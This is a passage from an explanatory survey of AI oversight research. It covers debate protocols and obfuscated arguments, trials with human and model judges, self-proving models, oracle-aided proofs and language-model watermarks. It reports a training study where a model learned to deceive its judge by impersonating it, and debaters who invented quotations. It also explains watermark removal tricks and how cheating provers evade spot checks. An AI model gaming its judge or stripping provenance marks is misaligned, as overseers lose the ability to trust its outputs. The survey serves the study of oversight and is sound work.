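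Suppose Alice splits the false claim into four parts at a time, which gives 1,024 final claims after five rounds. Bob gives the original claim probability 0, so Alice gets no bonus. Bob then says that exactly one of the four parts is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his first estimate, because one false part makes the whole claim false. Whichever part Alice picks, Bob has given it a 3/4 chance of being true. In later rounds this rises to 15/16, 63/64, 255/256 and finally 1,023/1,024. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, her average payoff is zero whichever direction she bets Bob's error lies in.

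The theorem has two parts. If Alice can correctly answer every claim that may come up, and the argument meets the stability condition described below, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however much computing power Bob has. And for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob keeps Alice's average payoff at or below

(share of questions Alice answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be any small positive number. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, for example, honesty earns at least 1/64, and an Alice who is right half the time earns at most 1/128 + η.

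This Bob needs on the order of q·2³ᵠ·n·d²/η² steps for questions of length n, and each step may run a copy of Alice. The factor 2³ᵠ is about 4,000 for q = 4 and a billion for q = 10, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

Bob's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as Alice can't distinguish them from the truth. The proof starts with uninformative estimates, corrects them whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in their errors, and bounds the number of corrections needed. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

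### Arguments that are too delicate

A split of a larger claim into parts is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the larger claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are coordinated.

For example, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, errors must affect at least a quarter of those studies to overturn the claim that most studies find it effective. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are always wrong together, each one is wrong with probability 1/4, and the majority is always overturned. So ρ is 4, whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

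If a claim instead needs all q of its parts to be true, a single error in a random place overturns it, so ρ = q, the worst value any split can have. Every argument therefore meets the condition for some ρ, but the guarantee is useful only when ρ is much smaller than q. For the honest argument with 1,024 necessary steps, split four ways, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096. A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates as in the example above and lose only 1/1,024 on average. Noticing such a small difference would again take more debates than there are steps to check.

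Long mathematical proofs fail in this way, and so does the argument that a contract is acceptable when every passage has to be sound. Prover-estimator debate rejects such arguments even when they are correct and both debaters know it, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety. If Alice also knows a stable argument for the same conclusion, training should favour that one. They suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

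The main theorem in the original 2025 version was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and co-wrote the corrected version of July 2026, which uses the probability of each claim by itself.

### How much the judge has to read

Someone has to judge each debate, so the total work depends on more than the number of debates. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly.

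Suppose a circuit of s logic gates, each with two inputs, computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each place to look based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different places.

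The logarithmic bound above holds for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed piece of advice for each input length. Letting the judge use random numbers does not change this class.

These bounds are close together, and showing that judges need even a few more bits could be as hard as making progress on circuit size, a central open problem in complexity theory. Proving that a particular problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that every circuit for the problem has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for a problem of this kind is about 5n.

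The measure counts only what the judge looks up. Alice still has to write out the whole computation, and the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the result does not protect against obfuscated arguments.

### Trials with people and language models

The theorems assume that the judge settles small questions correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well 507 people and several language models judge short debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

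| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Several people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. When people instead questioned a single system that argued for one answer, right or wrong, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped people, but even the weighted votes were wrong a third of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller gain of 6.9% for people judging claims about COVID-19. In that study, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the people.

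Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. They compared debate with a set-up in which the system defended its answer with no critic. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models and had no effect for two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although the theory relies mostly on the later rounds. Elasky and colleagues say that their protocol differs from the theoretical ones.

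Few trials have trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show this improvement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, Alice learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob as a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers.

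This result depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The theorems don't cover this problem, because their judge isn't swayed by long or emphatic answers.

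None of these experiments tests whether an honest debater can beat an obfuscated argument. The debates are too short to split a claim many times. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that the original idea involved dozens of rounds, while current experiments use about two. The judges can also often work out the answer themselves. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model could solve about 66% of the problems alone. Irving also described a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which debaters quoted from a story that the judge couldn't see. Honest debaters still won when the software stopped verifying the quotations. Without that check, two skilled debaters would have no reason to be honest, so Irving suspects that the models were bad at lying, gave themselves away or were already inclined to tell the truth.

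In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions with small models, starting with one of about a billion parameters. Training did not produce honest debate. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what gradient-based training can learn. Their experiment can't rule out simpler explanations, since models this small may be unable to split claims sensibly, and the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's answers, whereas in the theorem Bob's only incentive is to limit Alice's winnings.

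## Checking a single AI system without an opponent

Debate requires two systems of similar ability, at least one of them honest. A developer could drop both requirements if a single system could prove its answers correct to a much weaker checker. Cryptographers developed such proofs so that customers could check computations run on rented computers, long before anyone applied them to AI.

### Proofs for rented computation

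Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly-efficient proofs in 2008, in "Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles". The muggles, or people without magic powers, are honest provers with ordinary computers instead of unlimited ones. The protocol treats a computation as a circuit of logic gates arranged in layers. The prover states the output, and the algebraic technique behind IP = PSPACE turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the input is left, which the verifier can check alone. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but barely with the number of gates. The protocol therefore saves the verifier a lot of work if the circuit is wide and shallow, but none if every step depends on the one before it.

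In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to check any claim in NP with very short messages, provided that cheating provers are efficient. The prover first rewrites its evidence as a probabilistically checkable proof, a format in which a false claim causes errors in so many places that a few random look-ups will probably find one. This proof is too long to send, so the prover commits to it with a hash tree. The prover computes a short fingerprint of each pair of entries, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one, the root, remains. The verifier receives the root and only then picks the places to look up. To reveal one of a million entries, the prover sends that entry and the 20 fingerprints that link it to the root. To change an entry after sending the root, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, which is assumed to be infeasible. Chen and colleagues note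 that descendants of this protocol are already widely used in practice.

### Models trained to prove their answers

A student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but this doesn't tell the student whether 42 is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training the model to prove each answer to a verification program V. For every question and every wrong answer, V must accept with probability at most s, whatever the prover does. A model is β-self-proving if

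Pr[V accepts the model's answer y to question x after questioning the model] ≥ β,

where x comes from the usual distribution of questions. Such a model answers at least a share β − s of questions correctly. With β = 0.9 and s equal to one in a million, the student gets a proof for at least 90% of typical questions. A wrong answer passes at most one time in a million, even if the question is unusual or someone has tampered with the model. So the average-case guarantee covers only how often the model is useful, while the protection against errors applies to every question.

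Amit and colleagues give two training methods. Transcript learning trains the model to imitate conversations that V accepted. The developer can produce these by running an honest prover, if an efficient one exists, or by working backwards from the solution. For example, one way to certify that p is prime uses the factors of p − 1, which are hard to find when p is large. The developer can instead choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model answers V's questions itself, and training reinforces only the conversations that V accepts. This works only if the model already convinces V some of the time, and transcript learning can get it to that point.

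They prove that transcript learning reaches a success rate of 1 − ε after a number of examples proportional to (C/ε)², where C is the length of the prover's messages. The proof assumes that the training problem has no misleading local optima, which is rarely true of neural networks. They also tested the approach on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, where a proof can be very short. For example, you can prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 by checking that 6 divides both and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The equation implies that any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 6, so none can be larger.

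According to Amit and colleagues, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a popular way of training language models, implements their second method. But the guarantee depends on someone having written V and proved it sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts these hand-crafted verifiers with trained ones. A trained verifier could cover more tasks, but nobody can prove it sound by analysing a short specification. The theory of self-proving models applies to any task that already has an interactive proof, which contract review does not.

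### Why one false answer is enough

The delegation protocols above need a formula for everything they check, but the correctness of a contract depends on answers from people. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol with one prover can remove this difficulty in general. The paper considers an oracle that gives a random but fixed answer to each question. For some computations that ask this oracle t questions, any verifier must also ask it on the order of t questions. This holds however many messages the prover and verifier exchange, and even if the verifier can run for longer than the computation.

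In the earlier example of a computation that reports whether a million answers include an odd number of yeses, a cheating prover could pick one question at random, pretend that its answer is the opposite, and otherwise run the honest prover's program. It would send exactly the messages an honest prover would send if that answer really were the opposite, so the verifier could detect the lie only by looking up that question.

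The cheating prover does no more work than the honest one, so protection against efficient cheaters alone is equally impossible.

Barbara and colleagues also consider claims that a solution exists, where only the prover knows the solution. For some of these claims, the prover has to send on the order of t bits, even if the verifier can look up many more than t answers.

### Committing to the answers before the spot check

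Chen and colleagues avoid this barrier by requiring the computation to be robust. It is ε-robust if its result stays correct even when a fraction ε of its questions get wrong answers. If a wrong answer changes which questions come next, the later answers count as right if they are correct for the questions actually asked. A majority vote over a million judgments is robust if the vote is never close, but the odd-or-even computation is not robust at all.

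For robust computations, their simplest protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question it put to the oracle, with the answer. It sends the verifier only the root of a hash tree for this list.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list matching the root, and that the computation asks these questions and accepts when it receives these answers.
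3. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if every answer matches.

Step 2 uses the list instead of the oracle, so the prover can use tools that fail for computations with an oracle. The verifier still has to check that the list is mostly true. Robustness means that any list that supports a false claim contains more than a fraction ε of false answers. The prover has already sent the root, so it can't replace these answers after learning which entries the verifier has picked.

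If 1% of the answers are false, the probability that 200 random checks all miss them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With 600 checks it falls to about 0.0024. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of false answers but not on the length of the list, so 600 human judgments are enough whether the computation uses ten thousand judgments or a hundred million.

This protocol protects only against efficient cheaters, since a prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same root. Chen and colleagues also give protocols without this weakness, which use an interactive proof of proximity. In such a proof, the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would support the claim. The verifier gets the entries from the prover, checks the answers with the oracle, and then uses the 2008 protocol to confirm that the computation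 asks those questions. If some questions depend on earlier answers, the parties repeat this level by level, and the prover sends checksums at the start so that it can't later switch between similar lists.

The table below lists the resources required, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions the computation asks, D is the number of layers in its circuit, and d is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers. In the first two rows, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ).

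| Computation | Protects against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions independent of earlier answers | All cheaters | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with d levels of questions | All cheaters | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with any questions | Efficient cheaters | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Efficient cheaters | 1 | Logarithmic | n |

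Protecting against all cheaters takes a lot of computing time. With a million questions (D), 100 layers (ℓ) and ε = 1%, the term εℓD alone is a million, so the verifier saves human judgments but hardly any computing time.

The last row replaces the robustness condition with a requirement that the oracle be a low-degree polynomial O over a large finite set of numbers. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is its answer. Since O is also a polynomial, an honest prover can choose F so that F(z) = O(G(z)) at every point z, including points that don't correspond to any question. The verifier picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and checks that F(u) equals the oracle's value for O(G(u)). If F is wrong anywhere, it can agree with O(G(z)) only at a limited number of points. With polynomials of degree up to 10¹² and 2¹²⁸ possible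 values of u, the chance that the verifier picks one of those points is less than one in 10²⁶. A single look-up is therefore enough, even when one false answer would change the result.

However, the oracle has to answer at points with no ordinary meaning, as in the algebraic example at the beginning, and people can't do that. Chen and colleagues suggest applying the protocol to databases such as the web, since there is a standard way to extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so someone the verifier trusts would have to calculate it.

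### Confidential data and signed answers

Spot checks show the verifier some of the questions, which is a problem if the questions contain secrets. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) give the example of an AI system that concludes from medical records that an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that a physician would agree, but the employee shouldn't have to hand over the records. In another example, a firm claims that its secret drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

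Some computations with an oracle provably have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier is allowed to work longer than the computation itself. For example, a table could have a row for each of 2ᵐ possible molecules and a column for each of m tests, with every result a pass or a fail at random. A firm claims that some molecule passes every test and wants to prove it without revealing which one. With probability of about 37%, no molecule does. In that case, a cheating prover can pick a row at random and run the honest prover's program as if every result in that row were a pass. A verifier who never looks at that row can't tell the difference. A sound verifier therefore has to look at the right row when the claim is true, and because it has to name a molecule to ask for a test, the proof reveals which molecule passes.

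Debate does not solve this problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest debater knows it, the opponent and the judge together act as a single verifier, and the same theorem applies.

Chiesa and colleagues then have the oracle digitally sign each question and answer. The prover keeps the signed record and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a record with valid signatures and that the computation accepts with these answers. This works for every computation with a signed oracle and assumes only that hash functions exist for which nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output. The verifier doesn't have to check any answer with the oracle. It needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation, but it has to trust the signer, who sees all the questions.

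A laboratory could sign its test results, and trusted hardware could sign the contents of a database. Signatures are less useful for saving human effort. In the spot-check protocol, the prover can predict people's answers, and people answer only the questions the verifier picks. A prediction has no signature, so with a signed oracle a person has to answer every question that arises in the computation.

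*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) adapts both approaches to AI systems that work with a user over a long time. The prover keeps a short proof of everything done so far and updates it after each step, without going back over the earlier steps. The constructions rely on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE). If the oracle's answers are signed, anyone can check the proof without consulting the oracle, and the computation needn't be robust.

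Without signatures, the computation has to be robust and the verifier needs a secret key. Because the protocol isn't interactive, the verifier can't pick random entries after the prover commits, so the set-up procedure picks them in advance and hides them from the prover. For ε = 1% and a security parameter of 128, the verifier checks up to 25,600 answers. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that the secrecy is necessary in one important case. Suppose a computation reports the majority of a long list of answers, and a public checking program without randomness looks up only a few of them. The prover can work out in advance which ones. In essence, the program will accept the proof for an all-yes list even if only those few answers are yes and all the others are no. The claimed majority is then false, even though nearly half the answers would have to be wrong to support it. The theorem assumes that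 the public data from the set-up are short, and it doesn't cover checking programs that make random choices of their own.

Updating a proof step by step also requires more robustness. In a lopsided vote, for example, a single false answer changes the running count, even though a few false answers can't change the result. The guarantee for an intermediate state applies only if it would take many false answers to make that state wrong.

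### Are human judgments robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They also suggest creating robustness by rephrasing a question, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy of this kind doesn't help with the contract if every passage has to be sound. Suppose one of the contract's 1,000 passages is bad. With one reviewer per passage, a dishonest prover has to falsify one answer in 1,000, and 200 random checks find it about 18% of the time. With five reviewers per passage who all recognise the bad one, the prover has to falsify three answers in 5,000, which is a smaller share, and 200 checks find one of them only about 11% of the time. A majority vote protects against careless reviewers because their mistakes are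 scattered, but a dishonest prover can put all its false answers on the same passage.

The protocol works better for questions about overall quality, such as whether nearly all of a system's replies to customers are polite or whether most of the evidence supports a conclusion. To find a single bad clause among thousands, a developer would still need an opponent who knows where it is or a reviewer who reads everything. Prover-estimator debate has much the same limitation.

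Imperfect predictions are another difficulty, because the proof that honest provers succeed assumes they know every answer exactly. If a model predicts reviewers' answers correctly 99% of the time, it passes 200 checks with probability of only 0.13, so the verifier would reject most of its honest work. The same happens if reviewers give different answers on different days. A verifier could tolerate some mismatches, but then the computation would have to give the right result even when the share of false answers is clearly higher than an honest model's error rate.

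Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust, whether the protocols can run efficiently in practice, and how to model redundancy precisely. They also ask whether similar protocols exist for other kinds of oracle, such as ones a simple model could learn.

Their last open question concerns tasks that people don't know how to do. The verifier in their model is too weak to run the computation but has a full description of it. The incremental proofs of Goldwasser and Kalai relax this requirement somewhat, because the prover may supply a solution for the computation to check, as in doubly-efficient debate. But a developer still has to write out the full checking procedure.

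## Watermarks that readers without the key cannot notice

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's output that a detector with the key can find. It helps people determine whether an AI system produced a text. While on leave at OpenAI, Aaronson explained how to add a watermark without changing the probability of any word in his November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

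### Replacing the random choice

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT models have about 100,000 of them. At each step the network computes a probability for every token, and software outside the network then draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces only this random draw.

The software holds a secret key. For each candidate token, it feeds the key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. If p is the model's probability for the candidate, the software picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), a rule that Aaronson set out in an interview with Filan (2023). With three candidates, for example:

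| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Second word | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Third word | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.002 |

The scheme picks the second word here, although the model gives the first a higher probability. With different preceding words, the values of r would differ and the scheme might pick another word.

Each word still wins with exactly the probability the model assigns it. If r is uniformly random, r^(1/p) is at most t with probability t^p. The second word wins with a score of t if the other two both score less than t, which has probability t^0.5 × t^0.2 = t^0.7. The probability density of the second word's score at t is 0.3 × t^(−0.7). The product is 0.3 for every t between 0 and 1, so the second word wins with probability 0.3.

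The detector needs the key but not the prompt or the model. It recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In text written without the key, r is uniformly random and each token adds 1 on average. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high r, and choices like the one above add 1.78 on average. After 100 such choices, unmarked text scores about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and watermarked text scores about 178. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 is chosen whatever its r, so it provides no evidence. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal in OpenAI's prototype.

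The scheme has a weakness when someone sees many responses. *MirrorMark* (2026) notes that it picks the same token every time for a given prompt and key, because r depends only on the key and the last few tokens. A user who sends the same prompt twice could notice the repetition.

### Undetectable watermarks from one-way functions

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, removed this weakness. Their definition allows an observer D to query the original model and also a second system, which is either the original model again or the watermarked version, Wat. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

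|Pr[D outputs 1 with Model and Model] − Pr[D outputs 1 with Model and Wat]|

is negligible. D may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. Just as an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy, an undetectable watermark can't noticeably lower the quality of the text by any measure that an efficient program can compute without the key.

Their construction treats text as a string of bits. GPT-4 had 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough for each one.

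1. The software writes the beginning of the response with truly random choices, until the probability of that exact opening has fallen below 2^(−λ), where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128, two responses almost never share an opening.
2. It then uses the opening as a label for the response. For each later bit, a pseudorandom function of the key, the label and the bit's position gives a number u between 0 and 1.
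3. The software writes a 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise writes a 0.

Because the labels differ, the values of u don't repeat from one response to the next, so an observer finds no correlations. The detector tries every possible opening of the text as the label and checks whether the rest scores suspiciously high. A variant renews the label regularly, which lets the detector recognise an excerpt. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build pseudorandom functions.

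Watermarking is impossible where only one next word is possible. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". Christ and colleagues measure the room for a watermark by how improbable the response is. A response with probability 2^(−t) has t bits of entropy. They prove that if a scheme marks responses with only t bits of entropy, an observer can detect the watermark after roughly 2^t queries. A response with 20 bits appears about once in a million tries, so an observer can send the same prompt many millions of times and compare how often each response appears.

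High average entropy doesn't guarantee that most of a model's responses can carry a watermark. For example, a model could answer "done" 99% of the time and otherwise produce an enormously long random string. Its average entropy would be high, but the watermark could appear in only about 1% of its responses.

The published detector also has a very high threshold, a score about λ standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025). At that rate and with λ = 128, the detector would need roughly 600,000 words. With a threshold of six standard deviations, it would need about 1,300.

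### Codes that survive editing

Both schemes rely on unbroken stretches of the original text. If r depends on the last four tokens, changing every fifth token destroys the whole signal, because every run of five tokens then contains a change. Using fewer preceding tokens makes the watermark harder to remove but easier to notice, because short contexts recur more often. A user can also remove the watermark by asking the model to insert emojis at random places in its answer and then deleting them.

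Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, introduced pseudorandom codes, which avoid this trade-off. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. In a pseudorandom code, the codewords also look like fresh random strings to anyone without the key. These two requirements conflict because error correction needs structure, and a reader without the key must not be able to detect any.

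To watermark a response, the software generates a new codeword and uses its bits in place of random ones. Suppose the model gives a 1 a probability of 30%. If the codeword's bit is 0, the software writes a 0. If the bit is 1, the software writes a 1 with probability 60%. Half of the codeword's bits are 1s, so a 1 still appears 30% of the time, but the text agrees with the codeword 80% of the time. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the detector can run the decoder on it directly.

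The codewords of Christ and Gunn satisfy secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions whose bits must add up to an even number. The encoder picks a random string that satisfies all the checks, then flips some of its bits. Suppose each check covers three positions and 20% of the bits end up wrong. Out of 1,000 checks, about 608 would still hold, compared with about 500 in unrelated text, which is an obvious difference.

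However, an attacker can find checks this small by trying every set of three positions. Larger checks are harder to find, but each one tends to contain more errors. With ten positions, a check holds only 50.3% of the time, and the decoder needs hundreds of thousands of checks to detect the excess over 50%. Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which is about as fast as it can grow while decoding still works.

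Christ and Gunn give two alternative assumptions under which nobody without the key can detect the codewords. Both involve learning parity with noise (LPN), a relative of LWE in which the arithmetic is modulo 2 and the errors are flipped bits. The first is that LPN takes more than about 2^(√n) steps to solve. The second is that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve either LPN or the planted XOR problem, which is to spot a hidden parity check in otherwise random data. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the planted XOR assumption was false for the parameters in an early version, so Christ and Gunn changed the parameters.

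The code survives changes to any fixed share of its bits below one half. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that no code of this kind can do better, because replacing every bit with a random bit changes about half of them and leaves nothing of the codeword.

To handle deletions, Christ and Gunn replace each bit of the codeword with a block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. Random deletions shift the blocks a little, but most of the majorities still match. The watermark survives random substitutions at any rate below one half combined with random deletions at any rate below one, if the text is long, has enough entropy and doesn't repeat words too often.

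Any undetectable watermark that survives errors requires a pseudorandom code. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that applying such a watermark to a model that outputs random bits would produce a pseudorandom code. These codes need special assumptions. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) proves that almost no generic cryptographic tool is enough to build codes that tolerate a constant error rate through standard black-box reductions. One-way functions are enough only if the tolerated error rate shrinks to zero as the codeword grows.

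Christ, Golowich and colleagues set out to remove three further weaknesses of the earlier codes. An attacker could find the hidden structure in about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. An attacker with the detection key could remove the watermark with small changes. Golowich and Moitra (2024) had constructed a watermark that survives insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an adversary, but it needed far more entropy per word than real text has.

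The 2025 construction starts with a Reed–Solomon code, whose codewords list the values of a random low-degree polynomial. The encoder shuffles the positions and relabels the symbols at each position, using the same secret shuffle and relabelling for every codeword, and adds random errors. The new assumption is that the results look random. Leaving out any one of the three steps makes the general assumption false. The assumption follows from an older conjecture used in research on private database searches, but both are fairly recent, so cryptographers have had little time to attack them.

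Under a slight variant of this assumption, the watermark survives a constant rate of edits, even if the attacker making them has the detection key and unlimited computing power. But the rate it is guaranteed to survive shrinks with the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy reduces that rate by a factor of about 128.

### Four separate guarantees

People often treat a "secure" watermark as a single thing, but a scheme can have some of these properties without the others:

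| Property | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Undetectability | No efficient observer without the key can tell watermarked responses from ordinary ones. |
| Low false-positive rate (soundness) | The detector almost never flags a text that someone wrote independently of the key. |
| Robustness | The detector still flags a response after a limited amount of editing. |
| Unforgeability | No efficient forger can get the detector to attribute a text to the model that the model didn't write. |

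The 2023 scheme of Christ and colleagues is undetectable and sound, but the emoji trick removes the watermark. A scheme that always favours the same secret half of the vocabulary is more robust, but an observer can measure the change in how often the model uses each word. Soundness doesn't imply unforgeability, because a forger can study watermarked responses before writing anything.

Robustness conflicts with unforgeability, because if a watermark survives small edits, someone can insert "not" into a model's safety advice and pass off the result as the model's own. Christ and Gunn's scheme therefore has two detectors. The secret detector is robust to edits. The public one identifies exactly which part of a text the model wrote, and nobody can efficiently forge text that it accepts.

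Public detectors of this kind use digital signatures. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), the software signs a fingerprint of the opening tokens, then chooses each later block of tokens so that the block's fingerprint gives the next bit of the encoded signature. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) also requires the verifier to accept any text containing a long enough passage that is close to a real response. A response with one added "not" can meet that requirement, so unforgeability can rule out only texts that differ substantially from everything the model wrote.

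### What deployed watermarks provide

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. It replaces Aaronson's rule with a tournament between candidate tokens drawn from the model's distribution. In each round, a keyed function assigns every token a 0 or a 1, and the candidates compete in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, ties are broken at random, and the winners advance to the next round. The tournament has 30 rounds by default, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025).

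Suppose only the second word in the earlier example gets a 1. One round raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.51 and lowers the others to 0.35 and 0.14. These changes cancel out when averaged over all the ways to assign 0s and 1s. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates this theorem, which holds for any number of rounds. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text received more 1s than expected by chance.

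The software doesn't apply the watermark when a context has already occurred in the same response, so a single response has exactly the same distribution as an unwatermarked one. This guarantee is weaker than undetectability. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that repeated responses to the same prompt become more alike if the key stays fixed. An observer who asks the same question often enough might notice.

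Claude models now use a version of SynthID-Text, which Anthropic describes in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026. The detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the sampling settings. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says that OpenAI never deployed his scheme, partly because it feared that customers would switch to a competitor.

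Nemecek and colleagues tested the public SynthID-Text code on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than a change of random seed did. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of 200-token watermarked passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, the detector did barely better than chance. Llama's programs passed their tests 3.1 percentage points less often with the watermark, while Gemma's showed no measurable loss. The researchers used a simple averaging detector, so the companies' own detectors may do better.

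A false-positive rate of 1% is far above the negligible rate in the theorems. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays at this threshold would wrongly flag about 100. A stricter threshold would reduce this number but miss more watermarked text. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published the error rates of its deployed detector.

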